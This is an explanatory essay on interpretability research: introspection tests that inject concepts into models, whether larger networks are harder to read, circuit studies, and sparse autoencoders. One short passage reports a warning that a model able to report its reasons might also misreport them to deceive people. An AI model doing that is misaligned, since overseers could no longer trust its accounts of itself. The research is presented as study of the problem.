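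Researchers can put something into the network and ask the model about it. Lindsey computed a direction for "bread" much as the MIT researchers did for personality traits, by taking a model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for many other words. The model then read a message explaining that researchers can inject thoughts into it and asking whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the bread direction to the model's activations as it read the question and replied. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before writing the word itself, and name the thought correctly. Another model judged the replies.

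Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, the released models gave no false alarms. Insertions also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

The model usually failed. With weak insertions it usually detected nothing, and with strong ones the concept dominated its replies and they stopped making sense. In one trial where the inserted concept was "ocean", the model reported no injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

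The results varied a lot between models, and not only with capability. Models trained only to predict text succeeded no more often than they raised false alarms. Lindsey also tested versions of the assistants whose training discouraged refusals. Some of these often reported thoughts that nobody had inserted, but three had many more successes than false alarms.

In another experiment, closer to what users ask, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a conversation as though the model had written it, then asked whether the model had meant it. Opus 4.1 said it was an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the activations that came before the word, the model said it had intended the word and gave a reason. That answer depended on the model's earlier activations, as an honest account of an intention should, but it was false because Lindsey had written the word.

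### Noticing that something is wrong

Several groups repeated the main experiment in 2026 on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Both models reported insertions fairly often but were poor at naming the inserted concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever the inserted concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without detecting its content. They think that when a model does name the concept, it is because the insertion makes the model more likely to write that word.

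*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. It traces the model's ability to detect insertions to the training stage where the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Before its assistant training, Gemma reported insertions about as often when there were none as when there were some. Removing the activation pattern behind its refusals raised its detection rate about sixfold, which suggests that training models to deny having inner states also hides some of what they can report.

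| Model | Reports an insertion | Also names it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | | about 20% | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. For instance, Lederman and Mahowald exclude garbled replies, and the Gemma figures come from a weaker insertion than the one that worked best on that model. Lederman and Mahowald also found that insertions made Qwen claim other things. At one setting, 29 per cent of the time it said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent of coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims at that setting, but at many layers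 it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injected thought.

The wording of a prompt also affects accuracy. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama 3.3 70B a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, while a similar document helped a Qwen model.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a more basic objection. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so success can't show which of them the model detects. They added trials that altered only the text, telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported an injected thought on these trials as well. Even when they could answer that someone had manipulated the text, the models failed to tell the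 two kinds of trial apart. Llama mostly reported an injected thought, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues conclude that general sensitivity to anything irregular could explain the results, but they do not claim that models cannot introspect. They point out that a simple rule could pass the original test without any self-knowledge, by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some total got too high.

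Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, answer with a test that a model cannot pass just by sensing that something is wrong. The model reads ten labelled tokens and has to say which one received an insertion, or that none did. Three small open models averaged 44 to 66 per cent correct, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the positions. Accuracy was low when the researchers typed the concept words into the text instead, so the models were not just picking out an odd word. The researchers could also change which position a model reported by redirecting one or two small units in its attention modules.

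This suggests that the reports draw on something specific inside the network. But Zou and colleagues tested only concepts that had done well in an earlier round, and the models wrongly named a position in 11 to 37 per cent of trials where nothing had been inserted. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection if it meets Lindsey's conditions, whereas Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state. For a user, this disagreement matters less than the limited content of the reports, since "something is odd at position six" doesn't explain an answer.

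### Would a more capable model explain itself better?

If introspection improves with capability, more capable models could become easier to question even as their circuits become harder to trace. Lindsey thinks this is possible because the two most capable models did best. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that, among six small open models, the larger ones also tended to do better. In one test, which asked models to compare the strength of insertions, three Gemma models of increasing size scored about 85, 90 and 95 per cent.

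The trend is weaker than it looks. Among the other Claude models, Lindsey found no strong link between performance and capability. Singh and colleagues say that, if the original test measures introspection, Llama 3.1 70B has substantially more of it than the Claude model Lindsey tested. Llama is an open model from 2024, and few people would call it the more capable of the two. Differences in training seem to explain performance on the test at least as much as capability does.

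Noticing an artificial insertion is also different from explaining an answer. An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe, tested something closer to explanation. The researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different considerations when making a decision, then asked the models what the weights were. Unlike in most cases, the researchers knew the right answer in advance, and the models' reports matched it, although the models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves without observing the decision. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), the same study shows that this ability can be trained.

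Other comparisons have given mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model had information the records lacked. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

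Better introspection would not guarantee honest answers. Lindsey warns that it might help a model deceive people, since a model that can report its reasons may also be able to misreport them. Someone with access to the weights would still have to check its answers. A simple first check would be to ask a newer model how it added 36 and 59, trace what it did, and see whether its account matches the graph more closely than the earlier model's did.

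## Whether larger networks are harder to read

For a talk in about 2017, Chris Olah, who went on to start the research on circuits, drew a partly optimistic forecast of how readable networks would be as they became stronger. His curve starts high, because the simplest models are easy to read. It falls as networks get more complicated, rises as they approach human ability, and falls again once they pass it. Evan Hubinger described the curve in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a post from November 2019.

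Olah's explanation, as Hubinger understood it, was that weaker networks lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones. A stronger network can represent the real concepts, which people recognise because they use them too. A network that surpassed human ability would still have crisp concepts, but they would be alien to us, like the chess program's concepts that researchers have since tried to teach to grandmasters. Hubinger suspected that this last drop in readability would shrink or disappear if people had powerful AI to help them interpret the networks.

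### The valley of confused abstractions

The dip in the curve became known as the valley of confused abstractions. Olah gave the examples behind it in a comment on a later post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* The simplest is a network that recognises handwritten digits and has no layer between the pixels and the answer. It has one weight for each pairing of a pixel with a digit, so a person can see which pixels count towards a 7. With one layer in between, the network becomes very hard to understand. Large networks for small images are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories, is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1, a later, better network for the same job, is easier still.

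Olah asked people not to take the graph too seriously, calling it a vague intuition based on unsystematic observations. Olah also offered other explanations for the pattern. The stronger networks had harder training data, which may have stopped them from memorising individual examples, and memorising seems to make features less readable. Fewer of their features may also overlap. Or the pattern may be specific to image networks, or just to the ones Olah studied.

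Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the curve applies to language models. In an exchange reproduced in the post, he points out that one-layer transformers are easier to read than large ones, "which is completely unlike images". The post's author wonders whether today's language models are still in the valley. They may be, but the curve doesn't show where the valley ends, so the same answer could be given about any model that is hard to read.

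A commenter on the post more usefully suggests separating the amount of a model's ability that people can explain from the share they can explain. We may understand nearly everything a one-layer transformer does, but it doesn't do much. With larger models, the amount people understand could grow while the share shrinks.

### Testing image networks on people

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) systematically tested the optimistic part of the curve, where networks become easier to understand as they improve. They compared nine image networks, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

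The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network. A unit is a single neuron or, in the older designs, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. A participant saw nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that barely activate it, then chose which of two new images activates it more. Someone who has worked out that the unit responds to dogs' snouts, for example, will choose the picture with a snout. Thirty people judged each unit.

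With photographs as the reference images, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If people guessed whenever they didn't understand a unit, they understood it in about 60 per cent of cases and guessed correctly in half of the other 40 per cent.

Neither a larger network nor more training data made units easier to understand. The networks classified about 60 to 85 per cent of images correctly, and the more accurate ones were no more readable. None of the newer networks was more readable than GoogLeNet, the last network in Olah's list of examples, so the rise in readability that Olah saw up to 2014 apparently did not continue.

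The 80 per cent also comes from an easy version of the test, in which the two new images were the ones that activate the unit most and least out of a whole collection of photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with less extreme images. Scores dropped steeply even when they went only as far as the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. When the reference images were synthetic pictures that a program had generated to activate the unit, scores fell almost to chance. The units that people understood best in the easy version were often not the ones they understood best in the harder versions. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly, but much less about how it responds to other images.

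*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found another problem with the test. The study replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the range, which give almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on ViT-B/32, because they could still rule out an answer that resembled the weakly activating images. In the original study, people had scored 83 per cent on ResNet-50 and 80 per cent on ViT-B/32. Those scores are above the new baselines by 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 or 27 points for ViT-B/32, which reverses the networks' order.

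Colin and colleagues therefore designed a different test. Participants studied a feature and then clicked on the part of a new image where they thought it was active. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which express a network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, so the test did not depend on single neurons being readable. On a scale where chance is 50, an ordinary image classifier scored 86, while four newer general-purpose networks of the same size scored between 71 and 80. A network's performance on other tasks did not predict its score, but the test covered only six networks, too few to rule out a moderate link.

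The study has only one comparison between similarly trained networks of different sizes. The smaller of two ordinary classifiers scored 80.3 and the larger scored 86, which slightly supports Olah's view. The differences among networks of equal size must have come from something other than size, such as training. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score.

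### A circuit in a 70-billion-weight model

Until 2023, most research on circuits in language models used very small models. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the existing methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, in particular how it turns the right answer into the matching letter. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time on a standard test. Versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights got 25 and 26 per cent, about the same as guessing, so nobody could have studied this circuit in the smaller models.

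The attention module in each layer consists of several *heads*, which work in parallel and can each bring in different information from earlier tokens. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads. Each layer also has one module that processes tokens separately. To find which of these components matter, the researchers first calculated how much each one directly raised the score of the correct letter. They then used *activation patching*, which meant running the model on two questions with different correct letters and copying a component's activations from one run into the other. If this moved the answer towards the other question's letter, the component probably carried information about which letter was right.

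Of the model's 5,200 components, 45 supplied 80 per cent of the direct push towards the correct letter. Copying all 45 at once recovered most of the model's performance. In this respect, the methods worked on a large model with little change.

Some of the components, called "correct letter" heads, pick out the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. This step was missing from Anthropic's graph of Haiku's multiple-choice answer. Lieberum and colleagues thought the heads might represent something like "the second item in a list", and tested this by changing the questions. Changing the punctuation between the options made no real difference. With random letters in place of A, B, C and D, their simplified account of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and the heads hardly seemed to contribute. So the heads partly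 represent a position in a list and partly the letters A, B, C and D themselves.

Finding the components was therefore easier than explaining them. The researchers describe their results as noisy and at times contradictory, and could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less when patched. The work was laborious and covered six subjects that Chinchilla was good at. The researchers left most of the earlier parts of the circuit unexplored, including how the model determines the correct answer.

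### Two ways to build attention

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, May 2026), a much smaller study, makes the most direct case that size is not the problem. It compared circuits in three Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, and three Qwen2.5 models, with 500 million to 7 billion. The two families use different attention designs.

In the ordinary design, which Pythia uses, each head computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of the current and earlier tokens, and uses the results to decide how much of each token's value to take. For head *i*, the formula is

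output = softmax(*Qᵢ Kᵢ*ᵀ ÷ √*d*) *Vᵢ*

where *d* is the length of the query and *softmax* turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

Suppose the query is (1, 2), the key for "Mary" is (2, 1) and the key for "store" is (0, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers in the query and each key, then adding the products, gives 4 for "Mary" and 2 for "store". Dividing by √2 gives 2.83 and 1.41, which softmax turns into shares of about 0.80 and 0.20. The head's output is about 80 per cent of the value for "Mary" plus 20 per cent of the value for "store".

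In Qwen's design, *grouped-query attention*, each head still has its own queries but shares its keys and values with other heads. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads in each layer and only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. Engineers adopted this design because it saves memory, and many of the most capable models use it or something similar.

Venkatesh tested three kinds of circuit:

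1. *Names.* The model completes a sentence about two people. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a mango to someone, the missing name is Mary.
2. *Repetition.* The model reads a sequence of random tokens in which A is followed by B. When A appears again, it should predict B.
3. *Facts.* The model completes statements such as "The capital of France is", from a set of 493.

Venkatesh measured how concentrated a circuit is by switching off attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80 per cent. The fewer heads this took, the more concentrated the circuit. Venkatesh ran the test on facts twice, once with all the facts the model knew and once with only those that every model in its family knew.

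| Model | Names | Repetition | Facts the model knew | Facts the family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no circuit found | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Circuits did not steadily spread out as the models grew. On the facts that each Pythia model knew, the number fell from 135 to 4. The difference between the families was more consistent than any effect of size. That difference doesn't seem to come from how much the models knew, since Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-0.5B knew 265 and 267 of the facts, though Venkatesh worded the questions differently for each family. Venkatesh concludes that the design of attention predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does.

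Steps in the Qwen and Pythia columns differ in size. Qwen's heads share values in groups of six or seven, so one step disables a whole group. The five heads that Venkatesh lists as scoring highest for names in each Qwen model all belong to the same group. They probably score highly because the test removed the same shared value each time.

Counting individual heads removes Qwen's advantage on names, where it needed six or seven heads and Pythia needed two to five. For repetition, six steps in Qwen2.5-7B could affect as many as 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. Qwen is still far more concentrated on the facts that every model in a family could recall, with six or seven heads compared with 50 or more for Pythia.

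Even that result may not mean that the researchers found the circuit for facts. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important group is in the first layer and is the same for facts as for names. A group that both tasks need may do basic processing for any text, in which case switching it off would disrupt both tasks without showing where the model handles either one. Venkatesh found that switching off a random head in the middle of the network did not harm the names task. A better check would be to test whether switching off the important group leaves unrelated abilities intact.

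Venkatesh also reports that Qwen's circuits were more stable. The most important head for facts was the same for both sets of facts in each Qwen model, but changed in the two larger Pythia models. Such stability would matter to anyone monitoring a model by watching a particular head. However, the difference may partly reflect the facts used, because the two sets overlapped much more for Qwen. Qwen2.5-7B knew 330 facts, of which 230 were in its family's set, while Pythia-6.9B knew 357, of which 84 were in its family's set. In Pythia-160M, whose two sets were almost identical, the count did not change either.

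Venkatesh also claims that Qwen's fact circuits reorganise suddenly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Switching off the whole first layer cut accuracy by 36.4 per cent in the smallest model and by more than 90 per cent in the two larger models. The difference is real, but three models are too few to show how sudden the change is. Venkatesh writes that the smallest model's circuit took eight steps to break, but the results table lists one.

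The two families also differ in their training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Isolating the effect of attention would require pairs of models that differ only in their attention design. Aditya Singh's survey of attention designs, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), gives both designs 6 out of 10 for interpretability, but this score mainly reflects how many research tools exist for each. For now, Venkatesh's study is a decent reason to doubt that larger models are always more spread out. It is weaker evidence that sharing keys and values makes a model readable, since knowing which heads matter doesn't tell us what they do, as the Chinchilla researchers found.

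### Clearer neurons, but a smaller share of them

Researchers have also looked for an effect of size in single neurons, using a much wider range of models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion weights. They looked for neurons that appear in more than one model, which they call *Rosetta neurons*. To find them, they ran two models on the same 10 million tokens and compared the neurons' activations. Two neurons match if each is the other's closest counterpart.

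Larger models have more Rosetta neurons, but the number grows more slowly than the total number of neurons. The clearest figures come from pairs of Pythia models that had the same design and amount of training but different random starting points. The smallest had 3,072 neurons, of which 517 were matches, or 17 per cent. The largest had 32 times as many neurons but only 10 times as many matches (5,178 of 98,304, or 5 per cent). Untrained models had few matches and showed no such trend.

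The Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew. Dravid and colleagues measured each neuron's selectivity, meaning whether it promotes a few particular tokens or many tokens weakly. The average selectivity of Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while the average for other neurons stayed near zero. In the larger Pythia models, more of the Rosetta neurons responded to specialised text such as code and mathematics.

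One Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B was so selective that the researchers could use its activations to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. It scored 0.98 on a measure where 1 means finding all the JavaScript functions and nothing else. A non-Rosetta neuron that also responds to JavaScript scored 0.09.

Their explanation is that features compete for neurons. They rank features by importance, which falls in proportion to 1/*r*^β for the feature at rank *r*, with β greater than 1. They define a feature's clarity as the strength of its signal in its best neuron compared with everything else mixed into that neuron. The network has a limited total amount of clarity to give out, in proportion to its number of neurons, and making a blurred feature clearer helps more than polishing one that is already clear. The best division gives each feature a clarity of

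(*r*₀ ÷ *r*)^β − 1

up to a cutoff rank *r*₀, and nothing beyond it. The cutoff grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1/β.

Suppose β is 1.5 and the cutoff is at rank 100. The feature at rank 25 has a clarity of (100 ÷ 25)^1.5 − 1 = 7. If the network becomes eight times as large, the cutoff moves to about rank 400, and the same feature's clarity rises to (400 ÷ 25)^1.5 − 1 = 63. Features between ranks 100 and 400 also get some clarity for the first time. But the cutoff rank has only quadrupled, while the network has grown eightfold. The theory assumes that the number of features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons, so the features beyond the cutoff remain mixed together in a growing part of the network.

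This could explain why people disagree about whether larger networks are clearer. People who look at the best neurons will find them clearer in a larger model, as Olah did with images, while people who pick neurons at random will mostly get mixed ones. Dravid and colleagues found the same split in image networks, which fits with the finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that randomly chosen units did not get clearer.

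However, a neuron with no match in another model may still be readable, because it may respond clearly to something the other model represents differently. The measure of selectivity is also indirect, as the researchers say, because it is based on which tokens a neuron promotes, not on whether a person can say what the neuron does. Other methods can find readable features in patterns across many mixed neurons. A different design can also make the neurons themselves clearer, as Cammarata found by retraining InceptionV1.

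### The cost of more parts

The usual argument that larger networks are harder to read is that they have more parts, and many more ways for those parts to interact. Pythia-160M has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A head can pass information to any head in a later layer, so there are 9,504 possible connections between heads (66 pairs of layers times 144 pairs of heads). Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, which makes about 12.9 million possible connections. It has about 36 times as many heads as Pythia-160M but nearly 1,400 times as many possible connections.

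Many methods for finding circuits test these connections by changing them one at a time. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the computation this takes grows with the number of components. At one test per second, testing Chinchilla's connections would take 150 days for a single prompt, and each test takes longer on a larger model. Researchers who divide the network into features instead of heads have even more to test; the imitation of Haiku had 30 million features.

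Testing connections separately may not be enough, either. Some components compensate when a researcher switches off another, so a part can look unimportant because it has a backup. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that it is much harder to understand how circuits combine and interfere than to understand one circuit alone. Larger networks also have more room for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the length of the list of activations.

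Human labour is expensive too. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that having people test all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing the roughly two million neurons in a 30-billion-weight language model would cost around $7 million. We would learn what each neuron responds to, within the limited accuracy of the matching task, but not how the neurons work together.

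These calculations exaggerate the difficulty of explaining a single answer. Most connections have little effect on any one token. Lieberum and colleagues could calculate the direct effects of all Chinchilla's components from a single run per question, and only 45 components produced most of the effect. Only a tiny fraction of Haiku's features were active on an average token. If the number of parts that matter grows slowly, a person may be able to follow how a very large model produces one answer. Explaining everything the model does would be harder, because different answers use different parts.

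### What small models leave out

Nobody has measured how the number of important parts grows with model size all the way up to the most capable systems. The largest model in these studies, Chinchilla, dates from 2022. Most developers of the leading systems keep the weights secret, and often the size too, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on those systems or even say where they would fall on Olah's curve. Dravid and colleagues used only models that had not yet been further trained to act as assistants, and that training could change the neurons.

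The tasks are also very limited. Each of Venkatesh's three circuits produces one token, and the researcher knew the right answer beforehand. An agent that spends hours working on software may depend on many circuits in turn, with no single token to test them on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says the field's central open question is whether methods that work on narrow behaviours and smaller systems can handle the complexity of the leading models. If they can't, it says, the field "risks remaining a set of elegant but limited demonstrations".

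Barez and colleagues fear a wider interpretability gap partly because larger models develop reasoning that nobody can yet trace. Chinchilla is a small example. The version with 7 billion weights lacked the larger model's ability to choose the right letter, and a researcher who had explained that version completely would have found no sign of the circuit behind that ability.

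## Extracting concepts from small and large language models

If superposition explains why so many neurons respond to unrelated things, a model's features can still be found as overlapping patterns across many neurons. Since 2023, researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders to try to separate these patterns. Their results include the most concrete reason to expect larger models to be harder to interpret, although the method has since been heavily criticized.

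### Three features in two numbers

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on invented data to see when superposition occurs. One network had only two numbers in which to store five features. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

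The arithmetic is easier with three features. Suppose their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network adds up the directions of whichever features are present. To read a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. The two negative readings are interference. A neuron that replaces negative readings with zero removes them and leaves only the reading for A, which is correct.

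If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each concept is 0.5, half of what it should be. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and the activations are (0, 0), the same as for a text that contains none of them.

How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each of the three features is present on one token in 100, independently of the others. Of the tokens with at least one feature, 99 per cent have only one, and the network reads those correctly. If each feature were present on half of all tokens, 57 per cent of the tokens with at least one would have two or three. Most things a text can mention are rare, so a network can store many more features than it has numbers while seldom making errors as a result.

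This is a bigger problem for a human reader. The first number changes with all three features and the second with both B and C, so neither has a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues showed that this happens in small networks, but said it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones. Some researchers now argue that the evidence for superposition in real networks was misinterpreted.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

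Anyone who knew the directions of A, B and C could read all three features. In a real model, nobody knows the directions or how many there are. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to estimate them. It takes the model's activations for one token, *x*, and processes them in three steps:

1. For every entry in its dictionary, it multiplies the activations by that entry's weights and adds an offset, which gives the entry a strength.
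2. It replaces negative strengths with zero. After training, this leaves only a few entries active.
3. It rebuilds the activations by multiplying each active entry's direction by its strength and adding the results.

The rebuilt activations are

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *fₙdₙ*

where *fᵢ* is the strength of entry *i*, *dᵢ* is its direction, with a length of 1, and *b* is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following total as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

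‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *fₙ*)

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for using entries, weighted by λ. The penalty adds up the entries' strengths instead of counting the active ones because training works by small adjustments, and a count changes in jumps.

Without the penalty, training would not favour the real features over other directions that rebuild the activations equally well. Suppose that only B is present, so the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary containing A, B and C can rebuild them with one entry at a strength of 1. A dictionary made of the four directions along the axes can also rebuild them perfectly, but it needs two entries, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87. These add up to 1.37, so the penalty is higher. The same is true when only C is present, and when only A is present the penalty is equal for both dictionaries.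 Training with the penalty therefore favours the real features, provided that they usually occur one at a time.

The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. With λ = 0.1, using B at full strength incurs a penalty of 0.1. Reducing its strength to 0.95 adds an error of 0.05² = 0.0025 but cuts the penalty to 0.095, for a lower total of 0.0975. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI avoided this by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. This also lets the researcher choose the number of active entries directly.

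### From one layer to GPT-4

In 2023, Anthropic applied the method to a language model with a single layer and found features for concepts such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. But a model that small contains very little knowledge, and many worried that the method would not work on the larger models people use.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied dictionary learning to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on activations from the middle of the network. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token.

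Many of the features were far more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

Another feature responded to errors in computer code, including division by zero and "rihgt" typed for "right" in three programming languages, but not to the same typo in an English sentence. When the researchers increased the feature's activation on correct code, Sonnet predicted an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, Sonnet predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

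The features in the dictionary were mostly different from individual neurons. For 82 per cent of the features checked, no neuron in the earlier layers correlated above 0.3 with the feature. Templeton and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons and use each explanation to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features.

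In June 2024, Gao and colleagues published a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. They had also largely solved the problem of dead entries, which had wasted much of Anthropic's effort. In the largest Sonnet dictionary, about 65 per cent of entries were dead, meaning never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. In the GPT-4 dictionary, 7 per cent were dead.

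### What more entries achieve

Both teams found that larger dictionaries rebuild activations more accurately, at a rate they could predict. For GPT-4 with 32 active entries per token, the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted comes to roughly

error = 1.49 ÷ *n*^0.163 + 0.20

where *n* is the number of entries and an error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average activations. A million entries give an error of about 0.36, and 16 million give about 0.30. Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many entries.

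The second term stays at 0.20 however large the dictionary is. Gao and colleagues had not been sure there would be such a floor, and they suggest it may exist because the activations contain noise or some structure that isn't a sum of a few directions. Allowing more active entries lowers the floor a little but makes each token's explanation longer.

These errors are hard to interpret, so Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the rebuilt ones and measured how well it still predicted text. With the rebuilt activations, GPT-4 did about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its computation. The same dictionary scores 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the harm to GPT-4's predictions with the harm from deleting the activations altogether. Deleting them does so much harm that even a poor dictionary scores well on this measure.

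They also trained autoencoders on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design. With the number of active entries fixed, the larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and adding entries reduced the error more slowly. This is direct evidence that larger models are harder to interpret, at least by this method.

### Why rare concepts need large dictionaries

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. They checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables) and compared the results with how often each name appeared in text like the training data. Elements mentioned often nearly always had a feature, while those mentioned rarely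 did not.

A dictionary with *N* entries in use had an even chance of containing a concept that appears slightly less than once in *N* tokens. For the largest dictionary, with 12 million entries in use, that is about once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need around a billion entries in use to have an even chance of containing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

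This is unsurprising, because training an autoencoder reduces its average error, and a feature for a concept that almost never appears hardly changes that average. Dividing a common concept more finely can reduce the error more. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven but still had none for many boroughs.

The computation needed also grows faster than the number of entries, *N*. Templeton and colleagues reason that if a concept must appear a fixed number of times in the training data for an autoencoder to learn it, the data has to grow in proportion to *N*. Computation is proportional to the entries times the data, so it grows as *N*². A billion working entries is about 83 times as many as 12 million and would need about 7,000 times the computation. The experiments on GPT-4 were more encouraging. The data needed grew only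 as *N*^0.65, and at that rate a billion entries would need about 1,500 times the computation. But Gao and colleagues point out that this can't continue indefinitely, since each entry would eventually get almost no data.

More capable models generally store more rare facts and so may need larger dictionaries, which is a reason to expect extraction to become harder. But a model that improves only by reasoning for longer may not need a larger one.

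Even when a dictionary lacks a feature, the rebuilt activations may still contain the information. Templeton and colleagues note, for example, that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. They trained their dictionaries on text much like Sonnet's own training data, so they could not tell whether rare features go missing because of the dictionary's training data or the model's. Researchers who care about a rare subject could train the dictionary on more text about it, but that may help less if the cause is the model's data. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in toy models the network itself tends to represent frequent features better than rare ones.

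Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the same problem in synthetic data, where they knew the correct features. They invented 3,200 features, gave each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and generated activations by adding up about 20 features at a time. Some features appeared thousands of times more often than others. They then trained four leading autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 entries to match the number of features.

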